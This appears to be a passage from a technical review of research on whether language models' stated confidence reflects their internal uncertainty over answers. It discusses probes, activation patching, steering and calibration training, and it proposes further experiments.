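Suppose the hidden word in "The capital is Canberra" is "Canberra". After reading samples in the example's proportions, a perfect judge would give Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. After reading the summary "The capital is Canberra", it would give Canberra nearly 1. If all different words count as equally far apart, the distance between the two predictions is about 0.3. A summary that also mentioned Sydney and Melbourne might lead the judge to predict 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, which would reduce the distance to 0.05.

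Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score on summaries of known quality. A good summary scored higher than one that left out some possibilities or details in 94.2% of cases, while a language model that rated the summaries directly favored the good one in 47.9%. A summary that included the alternatives scored higher than the majority answer alone in 95.0% of cases, against 24.8% for the direct rating. This casts doubt on earlier work that trained models to write such summaries and evaluated them with direct ratings. The score is less reliable about proportions, since a summary with percentages scored higher than one that merely joined the answers with "or" in 83.5% of cases.

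The ICLR 2026 version of *SelfReflect* reports that, by this measure, modern models do not reveal what they are uncertain about, even with reasoning, chain of thought or explicit fine-tuning. But models could write faithful summaries once the researchers sampled several of their answers and put them back into the prompt. Models can evidently summarize a set of answers and express the proportions in words, but they seem to lack access to those answers before anyone has sampled them.

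This is evidence against the strongest form of the distribution explanation, in which a trained model could list competing answers as easily as it reports its confidence. It is consistent with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that a LoRA adapter can predict a model's own distribution of answers. That adapter matched the distribution in its token probabilities, so it still wrote only one answer at a time. A network may be able to produce answers in the right proportions without being able to list them.

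### Reasoning before stating confidence

A model can also write out rival answers as it reasons and then read them. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, using 270 questions from five datasets. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" when it stopped early. The model then gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage.

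Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80, but accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%. The 126 fact-retrieval questions are more informative because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on these questions rose from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy over ten short answers reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar number of tokens.

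Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no uncertainty it can access directly and has to explore its possible answers in text first. As further evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and predict which answer DeepSeek would give. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of that prediction predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

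The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.66 on facts without reasoning was already above chance. Poor stated confidence also doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since Cacioli's probes found a useful signal in Gemma when its stated confidence was nearly worthless. The reader's scores and DeepSeek's had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so similar AUROCs don't mean the two relied on the same information. Podolak and Verma also prompted DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the reasoning in their printed example includes the sentence "My confidence is high". A reader could use such remarks without tracking any rival answers.

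The result is consistent with *SelfReflect* if the two tasks need different amounts of information. Separating right answers from wrong ones requires one number per question, which the model may be able to produce after raising a few doubts in its reasoning. A faithful summary must include the competing answers and how often the model gives each one, and one chain of reasoning is a poor substitute for 50 independent samples. Experiments on fine-tuned models should therefore report whether the model reasons before it states its confidence. If it does, training may have taught it to generate and count alternatives in text rather than to report an internal distribution.

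### From wordings to declared meanings

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate procedure to convert its phrase probabilities into probabilities of meanings. The researcher first declares a list of states, such as "urgent" and "routine", decides which phrases express each one, and adds up the phrases' probabilities, as for semantic clusters. Phrases that match no state go into their own category. Dixon then rescales the declared states' probabilities to add up to 1, takes the log ratios $\log(p_k/p_K)$, where $K$ is a reference state, and applies a linear correction fitted on separate data.

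The target is the correct probability of each state given the evidence in the prompt. Dixon could calculate this exactly in simulated scenarios. He fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. The average Jensen–Shannon error was about 0.04 for both GPT-4.1-mini and an older small OpenAI model. With three states, the correction has only six adjustable numbers, so most of the information must already have been in the model's probabilities over phrases.

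That information was not directly usable. The correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the entropy of the correct probabilities was about zero before the correction and 0.74 after it. Grouping answers by meaning therefore isn't enough to make a model's spread of answers match the uncertainty that the evidence supports.

Dixon also compared phrase probabilities with numbers printed by the same model, using 200 human-checked short reports on financial markets. The phrase probabilities gave the right state 88.5% of the time and the printed numbers 81.5%, a difference of 7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 12.6). The printed numbers evidently left out some of the information in the model's own probabilities.

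To test stability, he reworded the prompts for 24 scenarios without changing the evidence. The estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When he moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. The estimates also responded to meaning. Contradictory evidence moved them in the correct direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases, and removing evidence made them clearly worse.

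The order effect matters for fine-tuning because training examples usually follow one fixed layout. A model could learn accurate confidence for that layout and lose it when the same facts are reordered, even if its confidence stays accurate under ordinary paraphrasing. However, Dixon's simulated scenarios limited the model to three response codes, so they tested rewording of the prompt, not the answer.

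## What probes and interventions find inside the models

Researchers who have a model's weights can look at the hidden states between the question and the stated confidence. One tool is the probe. In its simplest form, it learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

predicts a label, such as whether the answer is right, from a hidden state $h$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information. An intervention tests for use by changing the hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

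Kumaran and colleagues used probes to decode Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence from many positions in the prompt. At some of these positions, adding a confidence vector had no effect on the confidence Gemma then stated, even though the probe results alone would have suggested that these positions mattered.

### Probes for semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues trained probes in 2024 on models that are now old, including Llama-2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. For each question, they had the model write its most probable answer and saved a hidden state from one layer. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the semantic entropy $H$. To turn the entropies into two classes, they chose the threshold $\gamma$ that minimizes

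$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the average entropies on each side. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.6 nats, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.4. The probe learns to predict the class from the saved state, so it needs neither reference answers in training nor extra samples in use.

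An alternative to the entropy probe is an accuracy probe, which learns from labels of right and wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues report that entropy probes predict errors better than accuracy probes when the test questions come from a different dataset than the training questions. They suggest that entropy is easier to decode because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

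On new questions from the dataset a probe was trained on, the order can reverse, with accuracy probes ahead of entropy probes. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on seven newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the accuracy probes had an average AUROC of 0.771 and the entropy probes 0.759. On open-ended questions from MMLU, the figures were 0.679 and 0.628. We would expect this if accuracy labels teach a probe which topics a model gets wrong in one dataset, since that knowledge is less useful on other datasets.

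Entropy probes may transfer better between datasets because they detect how difficult a question looks, rather than how much the model's answers vary in meaning. A more specific test would use questions that look equally hard and that the model always gets wrong, some with the same wrong answer each time and others with different ones. The probe should score the second group higher if it detects variation in meaning, but would score both groups alike if it detects only difficulty.

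Another test would be to train the probe on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. If it predicted the first model's entropy just as well, the probe would be using information about the question rather than about the first model's own state. The same doubt applies to Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 embeddings.

### From one number to a density over meanings

Phillips and colleagues also tried to predict the whole distribution of answers. They trained a small student network that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question and outputs a probability density over answer embeddings $z$:

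$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}\bigl(z;\, \mu_k(h), \sigma_k^2(h)\bigr)$$

This is a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped curves, whose weights, centres and widths all depend on the question. For a question about Australia's capital, an ideal student would put a curve with weight 0.7 near the embedding of Canberra and smaller ones near Sydney and Melbourne. The training data were 32 sampled answers to each of 4,000 questions, with a separate model converting the answers into embeddings. The spread score, $-\log \int q(z \mid h)^2\,dz$, increases as the density widens.

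The table shows how well each method predicted wrong answers, as an average AUROC over the seven models.

| Method | Samples at test time | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | Yes | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Accuracy probe | No | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Student's density | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |

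The student performed almost as well as the sampled spread it was trained to imitate, although it saw only the question's hidden state. Both did worse than semantic entropy. Distance between embeddings is a rough measure of disagreement, because "Canberra" and "Sydney" may have similar embeddings as Australian cities even when only one is the right answer.

A density is more useful evidence for the distribution explanation than a high-or-low label because it also shows where the answers lie. But the question's topic already narrows down where they could be. A student that has learned to predict a city after "What is the capital of" can put its density in the right region without any information about how the model divides its probability between Canberra and Sydney. A better test would use questions that all ask for the same kind of answer, and compare the weight the student gives each competing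 answer with how often that answer is sampled.

The student is also nonlinear and has between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, so it may compute the distribution itself from information about the question. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the language model had already computed it. Neither the student nor the entropy probes can show whether stated confidence depends on what they decode.

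### Where Gemma gathers its confidence

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the output. The researcher runs the model normally and saves its hidden states, then damages the input and runs it again. In a third run, the researcher keeps the damaged input but replaces one hidden state with its saved version. If the original output returns, that state carried enough of the missing information to restore it.

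Kumaran and colleagues used this method on Gemma's stated confidence, though Gemma had no confidence training. Each prompt contained a TriviaQA question and Gemma's earlier answer, then a newline, instructions and a colon, after which Gemma had to state a confidence category. When they replaced the answer's embeddings with averages from other questions, Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest category.

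Restoring the state at the newline brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon's state brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring the state at the token after the newline had no effect. The colon result is unsurprising because the model computes its output directly from that state. The earlier effect at the newline is more informative because it suggests that Gemma computes its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later.

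The recovery at the newline was partial, perhaps because the damaged answer still affected every other position. Kumaran and colleagues also acknowledge that other routes contribute. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit, they blocked attention from the colon to the newline across 12 layers at a time. This changed the digit in at most about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control position. The route affects the digit, but Gemma usually printed the same one when it was blocked.

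Their swap experiment gives more evidence about what the newline's state contains. They took this state from a run on a question where Gemma had low confidence and put it into a run where Gemma had high confidence, leaving the second question and answer unchanged. This lowered Gemma's confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between runs with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. The two runs involved different questions with different rival answers, so a representation of "Sydney or Melbourne" would have been of little use in the other run. Whatever transferred was probably more general, such as a level of confidence. This is good evidence for the kind of signal the readout explanation requires, though the model could have computed that level from a spread over meanings.

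The signal also contains more than the probability of the answer's wording. The newline's state explained 38.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10.0%. These measures describe only the answer Gemma gave, so the comparison doesn't show how much semantic entropy would have explained.

Steering, patching and adding noise at the last token before the answer all failed to change Gemma's stated confidence, which is some evidence against the distribution explanation. Kossen and colleagues' probes read semantic entropy from the same position in other models. If Gemma's confidence depended directly on the spread of answers represented there, disturbing that state should have changed it. The model may instead re-evaluate rival answers after processing its own, or keep the relevant information at several positions. The researchers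 also edited this state along confidence directions, not an entropy direction, so they may have missed the information that affects confidence.

### Components that raise confidence

Stated confidence can also reflect a general bias towards high numbers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of this bias in two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question and then rate that answer from 0 to 99. They measured the bias using logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The measure was the average logit for a set of high numbers minus the average for a set of low ones.

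They took questions the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered its confidence. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. Keeping only the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, and keeping more raised this to over 85%. Removing those connections eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components with the largest effects were in the middle and late layers and were mostly the same across all three datasets.

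A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B shows that these components don't detect correct answers. The table uses the example question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", which the model had answered with "architect", but the numbers are averages over many questions.

| Replacement answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers | Top ten components shared with the original experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
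| The right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts. The components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, which fits the behavioural finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The second row does not test paraphrase, because it rewords the right answer and not "architect".

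The result covers only the selected cases. When Zhao and colleagues analysed questions on which the right answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same as in those cases. The models may therefore have another mechanism that is more sensitive to correctness.

Zhao and colleagues weakened the bias by subtracting an overconfidence direction from the top ten components, which reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But Platt scaling, which only rescales the stated numbers, reached 0.008 for Llama. Fine-tuning could likewise lower ECE just by reducing a general preference for high numbers.

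### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the information it contains about its accuracy because the two are represented separately. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

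Both probes worked on new questions. For the base Qwen model, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in its target, and the best stated-confidence probe explained 85%. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to read out information it has.

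The small cosine is weaker evidence of separation than it appears. If the probes have weights $u$ and $v$, the correlation between their predictions is

$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the components of the hidden state vary together. The cosine ignores $\Sigma$. Suppose that two components of the hidden state always rise and fall together, and each probe uses a different one. Their cosine is 0, but their predictions have a correlation of 1. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them almost as far apart as random ones, but those angles ignore $\Sigma$ too.

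The similarity also depends on how they compute the directions. When they subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. They attribute the fall to interference from reasoning, but their printed prompt asks for the rating first, and they take the hidden state before the model writes anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered.

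Miao and Ungar's interventions support the readout explanation more directly. Adding a confidence vector raised Llama's average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48.1% to 87.7%, while subtracting it lowered the average to 17.8%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose the strength of this edit for each question. On the MATH dataset, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

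In effect, this method manually connects an internal signal to the stated number, and fine-tuning could learn a similar connection. But the signal may reflect little more than the question's difficulty. The probe predicts average accuracy on a question before the model answers it, and someone who can't see inside the model can often tell which mathematics problems are hard. Because the prediction comes before the answer, the method also can't assign different confidence to two answers to the same question.

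### The same model before and after calibration training

To find out what training changes, we need to compare the same model before and after training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for reinforcement learning. If the model states confidence $p$, its reward is $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. RLCR's formula gives the same rewards, so the results are also relevant to RLCR.

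Training reduced ECE on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same final accuracy that always stated 35.8% confidence would score 0.230, so the trained model's confidence must partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier scores don't show how much of this ability the model had before training.

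Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with simpler methods on five datasets. ECE was 0.357 without training, 0.185 after temperature scaling of the stated confidences and 0.036 after reinforcement learning. Two kinds of supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.226 and 0.204 but also lowered accuracy. They conclude that reinforcement learning does more than rescale confidence. That may be true, but temperature scaling is a restrictive correction because it adjusts only one parameter. Isotonic regression would have been a stronger baseline because it could assign each stated confidence its observed accuracy.

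They propose that the model already had a weak internal structure related to confidence, and that training sharpened the late-layer mapping from that structure to the printed number. They examined this in four ways.

Across all positions in the response, training changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the confidence digit, and changed them little in the reasoning and surrounding format. The better calibration therefore probably didn't come from a new way of reasoning in text. This result doesn't show where the network changed, because altered hidden states at earlier positions could affect the digit without affecting the words in between.

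A logit lens applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows the digit the model would favour if it stopped at each layer. Before training, the model ended with most of the probability on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for many wrong answers and made the confidence in right answers less extreme.

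A two-dimensional plot of the final hidden states also looked more orderly after training, with confidence rising gradually from low to high. The plot is less convincing than the logit lens because its colours represent the model's stated confidence. The untrained model stated high confidence most of the time, so its plot had little variation to show.

The last comparison used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures whether two sets of hidden states have the same geometry. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states for the same inputs before and after training, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. The common linear version is

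$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the geometry is the same. At the position of the confidence digit, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable. In that model, CKA fell steadily through the later layers, although training had changed the weights roughly as much as confidence training did. CKA can therefore detect the effects of such training, so its high value after confidence training was not inevitable.

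These results favour the readout explanation because calibration improved a great deal while the output changed mainly at the confidence digit and the overall representation stayed much the same. They also agree with Cacioli's finding that, before any confidence training, the entropy of Gemma's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did.

But CKA can miss a small change that matters. Suppose a hidden state consists of 100 independent components with equal variance, and training replaces one of them. CKA would still be 0.99. If that component determined the stated confidence, training would have created a new confidence signal while barely changing the overall geometry.

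The lookup explanation can also account for these results. A pre-trained model already represents the topic of a question and probably many signs of difficulty. Learning to print "40%" for chemistry would only require a new late-layer mapping from these existing features, so CKA would again be close to 1. Guo and colleagues' evidence only counts against explanations in which training builds a large new representation.

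This result is also compatible with the distribution explanation, because the logit lens shows at which layer the number emerges but not what information determined it. The existing structure might summarize how the model's probability is spread over meanings, in which case training would have improved the readout of that summary.

Repeating Kumaran and colleagues' interventions on the model before and after training would help show whether training reuses the existing confidence signal. It probably does if a confidence vector from the untrained model also moves the trained model's confidence. Miao and Ungar found something similar for ordinary instruction tuning, where a vector from the base version of Llama moved the instruction-tuned version's average confidence from 87.8% to 11.4% when applied in one direction and to 95.8% in the other. Guo and colleagues did some patching, but they call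 the results suggestive because the patching changed only one token's state.

### Several signals that can disagree

People often state the readout explanation as if a model had one internal confidence that training connects to its words. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested whether different measures of confidence change together. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, and a simulated user then replied in various ways. Tran measured the model's stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of "True" when the model judged its answer, and the output of a probe trained to predict whether the first answers were correct.

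| Measure | AUROC for first answers | AUROC after the user urges a wrong answer | Average change after being asked again | Average change after the user gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.852 | 0.862 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

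Three of the measures ranked the first answers about equally well, but they then diverged, so they can't all have been measuring the same thing. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose and stated confidence fell.

The probe was trained to predict correctness, but its average score rose by 0.38 on 81 answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. The rise was 0.32 when Tran tested the probe on questions it had not trained on. Tran suggests that, for this model, the probe tracks whether an answer persists more closely than whether it is true. A probe can evidently predict correctness in its training setting by using a signal that merely correlates with correctness there.

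On new questions, this pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B but not in Mistral or Phi-4, where the probe's average change was negative. Tran registered two hypotheses before the pilot study, and both failed. The comparison of the four measures is exploratory. Tran did not intervene on the models, which had not been trained to state confidence.

The disagreement still matters for fine-tuning, because training on single questions could connect stated confidence to any of several signals, and an AUROC of 0.85 would not show which one. Testing the trained model after a user pushes back might identify the signal. If the model's stated confidence then rose when it repeated wrong answers, it would probably be using a signal like the one Tran's probe detects.

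### Changing the spread while keeping the answer

None of these experiments changes the spread over meanings while holding the top answer fixed. Kumaran and colleagues' swap comes closest, because it keeps the answer and changes the confidence state. But it transfers everything in that state, so a correctness signal, apparent difficulty or a summary of the spread could have caused the shift.

A more direct experiment could use the question about Australia's capital, which the model answers with Canberra 70% of the time, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%. The researcher would edit the model's hidden states until it answered Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%, then ask how confident it is in Canberra. The distribution explanation predicts that its confidence will fall. The lookup explanation predicts no change because the question is the same. The readout explanation also predicts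 no change, unless the edit disturbs the correctness signal.

Another edit could keep Canberra at 70% and move Melbourne's share to Sydney. Semantic confidence would stay at 0.7, while semantic entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.61 nats. If stated confidence then rose, it would depend on more than the top answer's share.

The experiment would also need an edit that moves probability from "Canberra" to "It's Canberra", which should leave confidence unchanged. Equally large edits in random directions would show how much any edit of that size changes confidence, and probes could check whether the edit also affected the model's representations of topic and correctness. The edit would have to cover the tokens after the answer, where confidence information collects in Gemma, as well as the last token of the question.

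Such precise edits may not be possible yet. Researchers could instead control the spread by training a model on documents that disagree about invented facts. For example, 70% of the documents about an invented town could name one founder and 30% another, while the split for a second town could be 90% to 10%. Questions about the two founders would look equally difficult, so a difference in stated confidence could not come from their wording.

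Running either experiment before and after confidence training would show what the training added. If stated confidence tracked the spread only after training, the model would have learned to use its uncertainty over meanings. If stated confidence did not track the spread either time but calibration still improved, the improvement would have come from something else.
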